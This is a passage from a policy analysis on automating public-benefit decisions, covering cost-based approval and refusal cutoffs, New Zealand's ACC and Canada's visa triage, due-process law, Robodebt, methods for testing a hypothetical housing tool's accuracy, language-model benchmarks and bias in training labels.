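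ACC also adjusted the cutoff to the cost of the claim. If a claim scores just below the cutoff, a second model estimates how complex it is, and the system accepts the simple ones because they are too cheap to justify a check. This is consistent with the threshold formula. If a wrongful approval would cost 100 and a check costs 50, the agency should approve any claim with a better than even chance of being valid. Claims with very rare diagnoses always go to staff, because there are too few past claims to give a reliable estimate.

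The system accepted 60% of the 33,000 claims it received in its first week, according to RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018). An internal review from October 2019, which ACC (2022) released after an information request, found that the system had accepted 1.18 million claims in its first year. ACC started with a cautious cutoff that accepted 70% of non-specialist claims. It lowered the cutoff after four weeks and again early in 2019, which raised the share to 90%. The automatic decisions had proved accurate, and the many referred claims were straining staff.

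Staff check about 650 of the automatic acceptances each week. By the time of the review they had checked 37,000 and found 7 that ACC should have declined, or 0.02%. At that rate, the 1.18 million automatic acceptances would include about 220 mistakes. ACC's consultants advised it to rebuild the models if the checks ever found more than 30 mistakes in 20,000 claims, and the highest count had been 5. This is one of the few published cases of an agency working to a numerical limit. However, the checks cover only wrongful approvals, so they will not find claims that the system referred to staff and staff wrongly declined.

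Canada uses a similar approach for visitor visas. The immigration department began sorting online applications from China and India with trained models in 2018, and added a model for all other countries in January 2022 (IRCC's *Question Period Note*, 2026). Like the department's visitor-record tool, these models approve only the eligibility of routine applications, including some from people who have visited Canada before, and an officer makes the final decision. By early 2022 the system had helped sort more than a million applications, and the department could assess routine ones 87% faster (IRCC, 2022). IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) puts the department's total spending on this kind of analysis at about 15 million Canadian dollars over five years.

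The department also aimed for officers to agree with at least 99% of the model's approvals. To check this, it sent 10% of each day's routine applications to officers who did not know what the model had decided. The models met the target from the start of the pilot until February 2020, according to the Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023). That is a good result, but it is old and predates the model for the rest of the world. The target is stricter than the 95% that the housing agency needs, which may be reasonable, since a wrongly issued visa could cost far more than 1,000 dollars. Like ACC's checks, it covers only approvals.

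### The people left in the slower queue

The main objection to automating only approvals is that it may leave everyone else worse off. They may wait longer, or officials may be more suspicious of them because the software did not approve them.

ACC's average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to 12.5, although the share approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%. If both figures cover the same claims, those that took more than an hour must have averaged at least 34 hours, compared with less than 18 before. The easy claims were no longer in this group, so the longer average doesn't prove that any particular claim became slower. But it shows why an agency should report waiting times separately for the people its software does not approve.

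Waits for Canadian visas are much longer. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's impact assessment of the visa system with posts by applicants on Reddit. One applicant wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Others described a job offer that might expire, or parents who might not arrive before a baby was born. The assessment gave the system a moderate rating overall and described its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". People who post on Reddit aren't a representative sample, and a shortage of officers could cause the same delays. Still, the posts describe harms that the assessment seems to have left out.

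The housing agency could also include the cost of delay to applicants in its calculation. Suppose a check costs the agency 50 and the resulting delay costs an eligible applicant another 100. The cutoff for automatic approval then falls from 0.95 to about 0.86, because checking people who are probably eligible now costs more. The cutoff for automatic refusal hardly moves, so including delay is a reason to automate more approvals but not more refusals.

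The evidence is less clear on whether the system makes officers more suspicious of applications. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse an application after the system flags it as high-risk. She also pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. According to its impact assessment, officers do not see the system's analysis or the rules it used.

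An officer could still guess that an application needing a full review was not routine. The department mixed in 10% of routine applications for its accuracy checks, which should make that guess less reliable and is another good reason to continue the checks. IRCC reports that officers still approve most of the applications the visitor-record tool sends them. That is reassuring, but some of the people they refused might have been approved by an officer who saw the same file without any sorting. New Canadian Media found no independent review of whether the visa system produces uneven outcomes.

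New Zealand has a useful safeguard against long waits. Under ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy*, a claim counts as approved if ACC misses the legal deadline for deciding it. Delay therefore has consequences for the agency as well as for the claimant. The housing agency could adopt the same rule for applications that Tool B sends to officials.

An approve-only rule covers only the tool it was written for. ACC also uses AI to flag long-term claimants whose cases staff might want to review, according to Insurance Business' *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use*. A wrong flag could put an existing payment at risk, so that tool needs its own assessment of the harm from errors and its own cutoffs.

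### The legal version of this calculation

American courts weigh similar factors when they decide how much protection the Constitution requires before the government takes something away from a person. The test comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could have had a hearing after the payments stopped, with back payments if he won, but he argued that he was entitled to one beforehand.

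The Court ruled against him by six votes to two, after considering three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much another safeguard would reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

These correspond closely to the harm from a wrongful refusal, the probability of an error and the cost of a check. The Court reasoned in much the same way, though without numbers. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare have almost nothing else to live on. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected the harm to be smaller. It also considered medical reports a fairly reliable basis for decisions (opinion reproduced by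 FindLaw).

The parties even disagreed about the error rate, although both of their figures were correct. Appeals reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people took to a hearing, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The housing agency could face the same dispute if it judged Tool B only by its appeals.

The test would not clearly apply to Tool B, because the test covers people who already receive a benefit, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection.

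Legal scholars have criticised the test almost from the start. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), Mashaw objected that the test focuses on technique and neglects the values that fair procedure is supposed to protect. For instance, a person may want to be heard even if a hearing would not make the decision more accurate. The calculation for Tool B has the same gap, because it counts prevented errors as the only benefit of a human check.

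Citron argues that the *Mathews* test is badly suited to comparing the costs and benefits of examining software. Working out how a system reaches its decisions has a high fixed cost, while the benefit is spread over many small corrections. If an independent audit of Tool B cost 500,000, no single applicant's loss of 9,000 could justify it. But the audit would save 540,000 in its first year if it prevented 60 of the 3,000 wrongful refusals.

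Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how large such a total can become. The government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their income over longer periods, then automatically told people it had overpaid them. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The government eventually had to repay or write off about A$1.75 billion. Each debt looked like a small individual dispute, but they all came from the same faulty method.

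The stakes can also change after a court or an agency has weighed them. *Adaptable Due Process* (2020) points out that many American welfare offices still use almost the same safeguards they adopted after *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, although a 1996 law gave them strong incentives to reduce the number of recipients. If rents rise or emergency housing becomes scarcer, a wrongful refusal does more harm, so the housing agency should recalculate its cutoffs.

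One way to improve the test is to require better evidence for its second factor. An article on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, argues that actual testing and error rates should be a central part of due process. That seems right for a tool like Tool B, because an agency can run it on thousands of cases and count the mistakes. Doing the same for the officials who assessed Eldridge would have been much harder.

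### Who sets the prices

Many people would object to putting a price on the loss of a home. The agency prices a wrongful refusal at 9,000 and a wrongful approval at 1,000, so it treats one wrongful refusal as equal to nine wrongful approvals, which an evicted family may find offensive. Karanicolas raises a more practical objection, arguing that risk-based regulation works better for predictable harms that are easy to count than for harms to individuals. Carney goes further and argues that risk-based frameworks misread welfare altogether.

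Any cutoff implies a judgment about how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful approval, even if the agency never states it. If Tool B refuses everyone with less than a 50% chance of being eligible, the agency is treating a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful approval. It seems better to state this judgment openly, so that people can argue with it.

The agency can also set fixed limits that apply regardless of the calculations. The ban on automatic refusals in Canada and New Zealand is one example, and it would cost very little for Tool B. Suppose 5,000 applications a year had scores below the cutoff of 0.006. Up to 28 of them would come from eligible people. Having an official check all 5,000 would cost 250,000, and most people would probably consider that a fair price for ensuring that a person looks at every case before a family loses its support. Other limits might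 cap the number of wrongful refusals per year or waiting times.

However, fixed limits can lead an agency to spend money on checks that catch few errors. If the agency also required a check of every approval, it would pay another 3.45 million a year and delay 69,000 people, nearly all of them eligible.

The agency also chooses the prices itself, and it has a reason to set the price of a wrongful refusal too low. It pays for wrongful approvals out of its own budget, while the refused household bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. If the agency priced both errors at 1,000, Tool B could refuse, without a check, anyone with less than a 5% chance of being eligible. Overworked staff create a similar pressure. If a backlog raised the real cost of a check from 50 to 200, the cutoff for automatic approval would fall to 0.80, but the cutoff for automatic refusal would rise to about 0.022.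 When ACC's staff were overloaded, ACC could respond only by accepting more claims, because its system could not decline them.

Publishing the weights given to each kind of error, and the reasons for them, would let outsiders redo the calculation. Canada already publishes the answers to its impact questionnaires, so publishing a few more numbers should not be difficult. The people affected should also help set the weights. Karanicolas suggests forums for public participation and bodies where agencies and civil society groups make decisions together. The housing agency could ask tenants' groups, former applicants and its own caseworkers how many wrongful approvals they would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal, and then run the calculation with each group's answer.

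These groups might disagree less about Tool B than their prices suggest. If one group put a wrongful refusal at 3,000, Tool B could refuse automatically only when the chance of error was below 1.7%. If another put it at 30,000, the cutoff would be 0.17%. An official would check almost every refusal under both cutoffs. Deciding how much public money to risk on unchecked approvals is harder. If a wrongful approval cost 500, Tool B could approve without a check when it was more than 90% likely to be right. If it cost 5,000, the cutoff would be 99%, and officials would have to check many approvals, since only 97% of those the tool recommends are right.

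## Measuring accuracy on the agency's own cases

The cutoffs for Tool B depend on an error table whose four values the agency has so far only assumed. To measure them, the agency has to run the tool on its own applications and compare the results with outcomes it has established separately. This takes weeks of expert time, but that is better than discovering the errors from evicted families.

### The test, step by step

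The agency starts by writing down which output it is testing and what officials will do with it. For example, "Tool B recommends approving or refusing a complete application, and an official checks every refusal" is specific enough to test, while "Tool B assesses applications" is too vague. If the agency later wants to use the tool's scores to decide which applications to read first, it will need another test.

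Next, the agency draws applications at random from a full year. Staff who pick "typical" cases by hand tend to leave out those with handwritten letters, missing pages or an applicant who has three part-time jobs. The sample should exclude any case that the developers used to build or adjust the tool.

Two experienced decision-makers then decide each case independently, without seeing the tool's output, each other's answer or the original decision. The outcome they settle on is the reference decision. The original decision is a poor substitute because it may reflect an old bias or be one of the mistakes the agency is looking for. The case file may also lack information needed to decide the case correctly. Until 2022, the DWP checked State Pension payments only against information it already held. Reviewers then began contacting pensioners directly and found new types of error, according to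 DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026).

The agency should run the tool only after the reference decisions are final, using the version and settings it plans to use in practice. If the developers see the results and adjust the tool, the next test needs fresh cases. Otherwise, the tool may score well because it was tuned to the earlier cases, even if it is less accurate on new ones.

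The agency then counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, since it has priced them differently.

If the results are good enough, the tool can run alongside staff for a few weeks with its output hidden from them. About 1,900 housing applications arrive each week, so a month would give more than 7,000 comparisons. Experts should review the cases where Tool B and the official disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, because both can make the same mistake. This stage often reveals problems that don't appear in a prepared sample, such as scans the tool cannot read.

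The last stage is a small trial in which officials see the recommendations and an expert checks each decision before it takes effect. The agency needs this trial because officials won't necessarily accept the good recommendations and reject the bad ones. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on difficult questions about food assistance. Those without help got 49% right, while those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate got 76% right. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easiest without help. The caseworkers could not look anything up, and they advise applicants rather than decide claims, so the exact figures may not apply to officials, but the agency clearly can't assume that officials will be as accurate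 as the tool they use.

### When the experts disagree

Some disagreements between the two experts are simple to settle. One may have missed a payslip, or somebody may need to phone the applicant about a fact the file leaves unclear. If the experts read a rule differently, a senior official or lawyer should decide what it means, write the ruling down and apply it to every case in the sample.

A few cases will remain where both answers are defensible under the law. The agency can record both as acceptable and count the tool as wrong only if it recommends something else. A tool that can only approve or refuse cannot be marked wrong on those cases, so the agency should report how many there were.

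The agency should keep the disputed cases in the test, because they are usually the hard ones, where applicants most need a reliable decision. Suppose the experts agree on 552 of 600 applications and disagree on 48. Tool B gets 11 of the agreed cases wrong, an error rate of 2%. If it also gets 24 of the disputed cases wrong once the experts have settled them, the total is 35 errors in 600, or almost 6%.

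The two experts agreed on 92% of cases, but they would have agreed on 58% if each had approved 70% of applications at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the experts' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (92 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or about 0.81, which most statisticians would call good. If kappa were 0.4, the agency would have a problem with its rules or its training, and it could learn little about Tool B from any test until it fixed that problem.

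### Right on average, wrong for individuals

In the earlier table, Tool B recommended approving 69 of 100 applicants, and 70 were eligible. A manager who compared only those totals would see a difference of one, although the tool made five mistakes. The agency therefore has to mark each case individually.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a national scale. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme used an average from tax records that often covered a full year.

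In an invented example, a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she is on benefits. Her average over the year is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200, the calculation puts her correct payment at only 200. This produces a debt of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,200 dollars in total, although she owes nothing.

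Her annual income is correct, and so is the average. The calculation would give the right answer for somebody who earned the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year. Comparing total incomes with tax records would have found no error, but a test on the actual payslips of a few dozen people with irregular earnings would probably have exposed the problem within days.

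Instead, the scheme left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The housing agency should check whether Tool B does anything similar, such as estimating an applicant's current monthly income from last year's tax return.

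### How many cases are enough

A test on a sample gives a range of plausible error rates, and the range can be wide. Suppose Tool B makes no errors in 300 cases. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

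| Cases tested | Errors found | Observed error rate | Plausible true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | Below about 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | Below about 1% |
| 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| 2,400 | 24 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% |

Four times as many cases make the range only about half as wide, so precision gets expensive quickly.

Perfect scores often come from small samples. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that leading language models correctly answered all 43 of its scenarios about an English-language requirement for immigration. It also gives the range of true accuracy consistent with that result, which goes down to 91.8%.

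The sample size that matters is the number of cases relevant to the claim. In a random sample of 600 applications, Tool B would recommend approving about 414, and about 12 of those approvals would be wrong. That is an error rate of 2.9%, with a plausible range of roughly 1.7% to 5%. The previous calculation allowed automatic approval only if fewer than 5% were wrong, so 600 cases are just about enough. The sample would contain only about 186 recommended refusals. If 18 of those were wrong, the true error rate could be from 6% to 15%. Even 6% is far above the 0.6% limit for automatic refusals, so the agency would not need a larger sample to rule out automatic refusal.

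Each group of applicants needs its own sample as well. If 5% of applicants are refugees, a random sample of 600 will include about 30 of them. If the agency found no errors in those 30 cases, it could conclude only that the error rate for refugees is below about 10%. The agency could instead draw 300 refugees and 300 other applicants, which would also let it compare error rates between the two groups.

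It would then have to weight the results. Suppose the tool got 30 of the refugees' cases wrong and 6 of the others. The raw error rate would be 36 out of 600, or 6%, but refugees make up half of the sample and only a twentieth of applicants. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of applicants gives 5% of 10% plus 95% of 2%, or 2.4%. Both the overall rate and the rate for refugees belong in the report, because the overall rate alone would not show that one refugee in ten gets a wrong recommendation.

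The DWP samples each benefit separately in much the same way. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) lists 13,043 randomly selected claims, including 3,998 for Universal Credit and 2,976 for Housing Benefit. The full sample is only 0.05% of all claims in payment. An estimate's precision depends far more on the size of the sample than on the share of the population it covers, so a housing agency with 100,000 applications needs nearly as many test cases as one with a million.

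### Testing a vendor's system from the outside

Suppliers often refuse to disclose their code or training data, which makes a system harder to understand. Its accuracy can still be tested, because the test needs only inputs and outputs. The agency keeps the reference decisions to itself, runs the applications through the product it would be buying, and records every result, including any failure to answer.

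An agency can learn more about an AI system by changing one fact in a case at a time. If it submits the same application twice, with the household's income just below the limit and then just above it, the recommendation should change. Changing only the font of a letter should make no difference. A few hundred such pairs can reveal a good deal about a system, even when nobody outside the company that built it has seen how it works.

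The main danger is that the vendor has already seen the test. The American memorandum on federal AI use encourages agencies to test purchased systems in real-world conditions and to make sure that vendors do not train on the test data (Executive Office of the President). The Open Data Institute (ODI) is releasing the code and data for CitizenQuery-UK, its benchmark of chatbot answers about British government services, so that anyone can run it. The benchmark is useful for a first comparison between products, but developers can train on its questions because they are public. The housing agency should keep its own sample private and hold back part of it for testing later versions of the system.

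The contract should give the agency the right to test the system before paying in full, forbid the vendor from keeping the test cases, and require notice before the model changes. Testing a system from the outside cannot show why its answers are right, so it might be relying on a pattern that happens to hold this year. If a vendor won't allow even that testing, the agency has no good evidence about accuracy and should not use the product for refusals.

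### Comparing the tool with staff

A fair test also has to include officials' mistakes. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that official error, meaning mistakes by government staff rather than claimants, led it to overpay 0.4% of benefit spending and underpay 0.4% in the financial year ending in 2026. For Housing Benefit, the figures were 0.5% overpaid and 0.3% underpaid.

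These are shares of money, and the share of people affected can be much larger. The 0.3% underpaid in Housing Benefit affected 3 in 100 claims. For Disability Living Allowance, the department underpaid 7 in 100 claims, but the underpayments came to only 2.3% of the money. The samples also leave out people whom officials wrongly refused, because they come from claims in payment.

American figures are higher. The US agriculture department puts the payment error rate for food assistance at 10.62% in fiscal 2025, above the 6% threshold set by Congress (USDA, 2026). This rate can't be compared directly with the British figures as a measure of officials' accuracy, because it adds overpayments to underpayments and includes errors that start with the household, such as unreported income. It also leaves out errors below a small limit, which was 57 dollars in 2025 (leppekja, *Do states accurately determine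 eligibility and benefits?*). Like the British figures, it covers only households that received benefits.

The United States measures errors in refusals separately, which Britain does not seem to do. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 44.5% of denials, suspensions and terminations in fiscal 2023 involved some error. Many of these errors were faulty notices or missed deadlines, but the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. The overall rate was 43.81% the next year, ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia (USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025)). Because rates vary so much, the national average is a poor guide to any particular office.

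The housing agency should therefore measure its own staff on the same 600 cases. The results might look like this.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool B right | 542 | 28 | 570 |
| Tool B wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 560 | 40 | 600 |

Tool B is wrong in 5% of cases and staff in 6.7%, but this difference could easily be luck. It comes entirely from the 46 cases where one was right and the other wrong. The tool was right in 28 of these and staff in 18. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur almost one time in five.

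Even if the tool were clearly more accurate than staff, that would not be enough to justify simply following it. The 18 cases that only staff got right correspond to about 3,000 applicants a year who would be worse off if the agency did so. About 10% of Tool B's recommended refusals are wrong, which is lower than the American figure of 17% but still means 3,000 eligible households recommended for refusal.

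Nobody has approved the existing level of error, either. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work & Pensions 2024-25* (2025) records the 37th year in which the auditor qualified the department's accounts because of fraud and error. Fraud and claimants' mistakes caused most of the losses, but in February 2026 MPs criticised the department for neglecting its own errors, which they said were "largely within its own control" (Dunton (2026), in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*).

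Software errors also tend to repeat. One official may refuse a family that another would approve, so the family might succeed if it applies again. Tool B would probably make the same mistake every time and for every family in the same circumstances.

If Tool B makes fewer wrongful refusals than staff, the agency should want to use it even though it is imperfect. But a fair comparison also includes other ways of using the tool. Letting it approve cases while officials check its refusals would probably work better than either staff or the tool alone.

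### Extra tests for language models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the agency should run each case several times and count how often the recommendation changes. Repeat runs don't increase the sample size, which is still 60 if the agency runs 60 applications ten times each.

A model that answers consistently can still be wrong every time. Simpson and colleagues wrote scenarios with nested exceptions, where a rule applies unless one condition holds, and another condition can override that exception. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7 of 68 scenarios about an invented law on spacecraft. They ran each of those seven another ten times, and the model gave no right answers in 70 attempts. In their first round of tests, all the models' errors were refusals of eligible applicants or valid claims.

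They then tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions. Wrongful refusals fell from 7 to 4, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. The agency should therefore rerun the whole test after any change to a tool's instructions. It should also reword the applications, for example by changing the order of the facts or adding spelling mistakes, and check that the outcome stays the same.

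By April most of the seven failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The model could just as easily have gotten worse. An agency that rents a model should ask for a version that will not change, where possible, and rerun its test on a schedule.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that sells an alternative in which a language model writes the rules as code and ordinary software applies them. Their product matched the answer key in all 225 scenarios, but the key consisted of the same kind of formal rules, which makes the result less impressive. The evidence about the language models is more useful, though the models are older. The general approach of having a model write rules as code is worth considering for Tool B, and the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments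 with it for American benefits.

The agency needs a separate test for missing documents. For example, it can remove the lease from a complete application. The correct output is then a request for the lease, and a confident recommendation should count as an error even if it matches the reference decision.

The agency can test whether the tool follows a changed rule by raising the income limit in the guidance it gives the tool from, say, 30,000 to 32,000 dollars, and submitting cases in which the applicant earns 31,000. A model that relies on what it learned in training will still refuse these applicants. Models can also apply a real rule from the wrong place. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) examines how often they give one American state's eligibility threshold when asked about another.

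Finally, reviewers should check each factual statement in an output against the file. They should count invented facts and omitted facts separately, because an official may notice an income that appears nowhere in the documents but is unlikely to notice that a sentence about domestic violence is missing.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, tests language models on benefit rules with 459 questions about American food assistance. Vals AI uses 230 of them for its published scores. A second model plays the applicant and answers the tested model's follow-up questions. By October 12, 2026, Vals AI had tested 50 models, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%.

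General ability did not predict the ranking well. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Claude Opus 5. Models did badly on questions about local office procedures, which are often not online, and about some recent changes in the law. Even an excellent score on a test of law or mathematics would not show whether a model knows what a particular county office does when somebody misses an interview.

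How people use the model also matters a great deal. The average score of the 12 models in the main study rose from 28% to 53% when the models could ask the applicant questions, and to 58% when they could also search the web. A housing agency that gave Tool B a form with no way to ask for more information would be using it under much worse conditions than those that produced the headline score.

In the benchmark's first version, Vals AI defined accuracy as the share of experts' criteria that the answers met, with about seven criteria per question. A score of 77% therefore does not mean that 77 applicants in 100 got a fully correct answer. If a model met each criterion 77% of the time, independently, only about 16% of its answers would meet all seven. Failures probably cluster in the harder questions, so the true share of fully correct answers is likely to be higher.

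A language model also does the marking. In a check, its marks matched the human experts' on about 100 of 124 criteria (80.6%). The agency can use automated marking to look for problems in thousands of outputs, but people should do the marking that establishes a high-stakes tool's error rate.

Vals AI concludes that general-purpose AI is not yet a reliable source of information about food assistance. That seems right for a member of the public using an ordinary chatbot. An agency can infer less from it about a tool that has the agency's own manuals, which could do considerably better, and little about Tool B, which has to decide applications from documents rather than answer questions.

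### What governments have found in their own tests

GOV.UK Chat has had the most thorough and most recent published testing of any government chatbot here. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, in which colleagues tried to break the system, followed by a test with a dozen users and a pilot with 1,000. In the first of two later public pilots, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and the team scored 1,084 of the answers. In the second, 641 people used the chatbot in an app, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. The Government Digital Service then released the chatbot without publicity on March 26, 2026, seven weeks before announcing it, to watch how people used it (Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026)).

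The team also measured more than accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including whether an answer sticks to official guidance, whether it is complete and whether the system performs consistently. Measuring these separately is sensible because a chatbot can improve its accuracy by declining difficult questions. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the reported accuracy of 90% applies to the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. That would probably be fine for Tool A, as long as visitors who don't get one can easily find a person to ask.

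The published figures combine harmless omissions with dangerous advice. An answer counts as inaccurate whether it omits an optional form or wrongly tells a widow she cannot claim. The housing agency should report dangerous advice separately, even for a low-stakes tool.

The Home Office's pilot of asylum interview summaries was better designed in one respect, because it included a comparison group. Over two eight-week phases in 2024, staff logged 334 cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the comparison group. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found similar quality.

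However, specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested how good summaries affect decisions, not what happens when an official relies on a bad one. The Home Office also acknowledges that the pilots were small, it did not choose the units to be representative, and much of the data came from staff reporting on their own work. Among the users surveyed, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries.

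The 9% failure rate is also imprecise because the pilot was small. If the 334 logged cases were the ones whose summaries passed, the tool produced about 367 summaries, and the true failure rate could be from about 6% to 12%. When an MP asked in April 2026 how the department keeps faulty summaries from caseworkers, the minister replied that the tool is an aid and cannot decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). That describes its role fairly, but an official may still refuse a claim without ever learning that the applicant mentioned torture. A better test would have two specialists list the important facts in each transcript, then count how many of those facts the summary left out.

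New York City's business chatbot shows what can happen when a government releases a tool without enough testing of this kind. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The chatbot also said that shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in the city.

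These were ordinary questions with clear answers, and the reporters found the errors without access to the code. Before the launch, the city could have asked its own enforcement staff for the 300 rules that businesses break most often and checked the chatbot's answers about them. After the report, the city left the chatbot online with a warning that its answers might be wrong, which is of little use to a tenant whose landlord has already followed the advice.

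## How past bias enters the training records

A test might show that Tool B is wrong about refugees five times as often as about other applicants. The cause is often in its training records. Each record pairs the facts of an old application with a label, such as "fraud confirmed", which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. Officials produced these labels during their ordinary work. They checked some people more than others, made mistakes, and had better information about some applicants than others. Nothing in the data distinguishes these effects from real differences between applicants.

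### Unequal scrutiny

An agency finds errors only where it looks for them. Suppose two groups, A and B, each make 10,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims are incorrect. The agency investigates a random 10% of group A's claims and a random 20% of group B's, and its investigators always reach the right answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 500 | 500 |
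| Claims investigated | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed as incorrect | 50 | 100 |
| Confirmed, as a share of all claims | 0.5% | 1% |
| Confirmed, as a share of investigated claims | 5% | 5% |

Developers often label every unexamined claim as correct, because that gives them far more data. A model trained this way would learn that group B is twice as risky as group A, although the two groups have the same error rate. It would also learn from 850 incorrect claims labeled "correct". A model trained only on the 3,000 investigated claims would learn that both groups have an error rate of 5%.

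American tax audits show how such a difference in scrutiny can arise. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) pays money to low- and middle-income workers through the tax system. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 1.45% of returns that claimed the credit for 2014, but only 0.31% of other returns. The paper traces the heavy auditing to a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. If developers trained a model on all tax returns and labelled the unaudited ones as correct, its predictions of which returns contain errors would partly reflect the extra auditing that resulted from that deal.

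### How the error feeds itself

Now suppose the agency can afford 3,000 investigations a year and divides them between the two groups in proportion to the flawed model's risk scores. Group A gets 1,000 and group B gets 2,000. Investigators again confirm 50 incorrect claims in group A and 100 in group B, which seems to show that the model was right, so the error can persist indefinitely.

The bias grows if the agency concentrates on the highest scores, as agencies with few investigators tend to do. For example, a group with twice the score might get four times as many investigations, and a group with four times the score 16 times as many, while developers retrain the model each year on the latest files.

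| Year | Investigations (A / B) | Confirmed as incorrect (A / B) | How much riskier B appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50 / 100 | 2 times |
| 2 | 600 / 2,400 | 30 / 120 | 4 times |
| 3 | 176 / 2,824 | 9 / 141 | 16 times |

In the fourth year, group A would get about 12 investigations, and nearly all of its 500 incorrect claims would go unnoticed. A manager who looked only at the total would see no problem, because investigators confirm 150 incorrect claims every year. The clue is that investigators find an error in 5% of their investigations in both groups, however the agency divides the investigations between them.

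### Selective labels

Training only on investigated claims worked in this example because the agency chose them at random. Officials usually investigate claims that look suspicious, and those claims don't represent the rest. Suppose the agency investigated 200 claims from group A, all after tip-offs, and found errors in 50. It still chose 2,000 claims from group B at random and found errors in 100. A model trained on the investigated claims would learn error rates of 25% for group A and 5% for group B, so group A would now appear five times as risky.

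This is the problem of selective labels, where an agency knows outcomes only for the cases that past officials chose to examine or approve. The housing agency is likely to have it too. A later check may reveal that it approved somebody who was not entitled to support, but if it refuses somebody who is entitled, it will probably never find out unless the person appeals. Tool B's records would then contain many corrected approvals but few corrected refusals.

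The most reliable solution is to examine some cases at random, whatever their score. The IRS does this with about 13,500 to 15,500 tax returns a year, which its staff check almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to estimate what the IRS would have found if it had selected returns differently. At 50 dollars a check, the housing agency could fully examine 1,000 random applications a year for 50,000 dollars, which is small compared with the cost of the errors Tool B might otherwise learn.

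### Mistakes that become labels

Random selection does not help if officials then record the wrong answer. Case files often do not distinguish people who were not entitled to a benefit from people who didn't prove their entitlement in time. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of EITC claimants by mail, and if it gets no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim. A taxpayer who has moved house or does not understand the letter may therefore be recorded as having made an incorrect claim.

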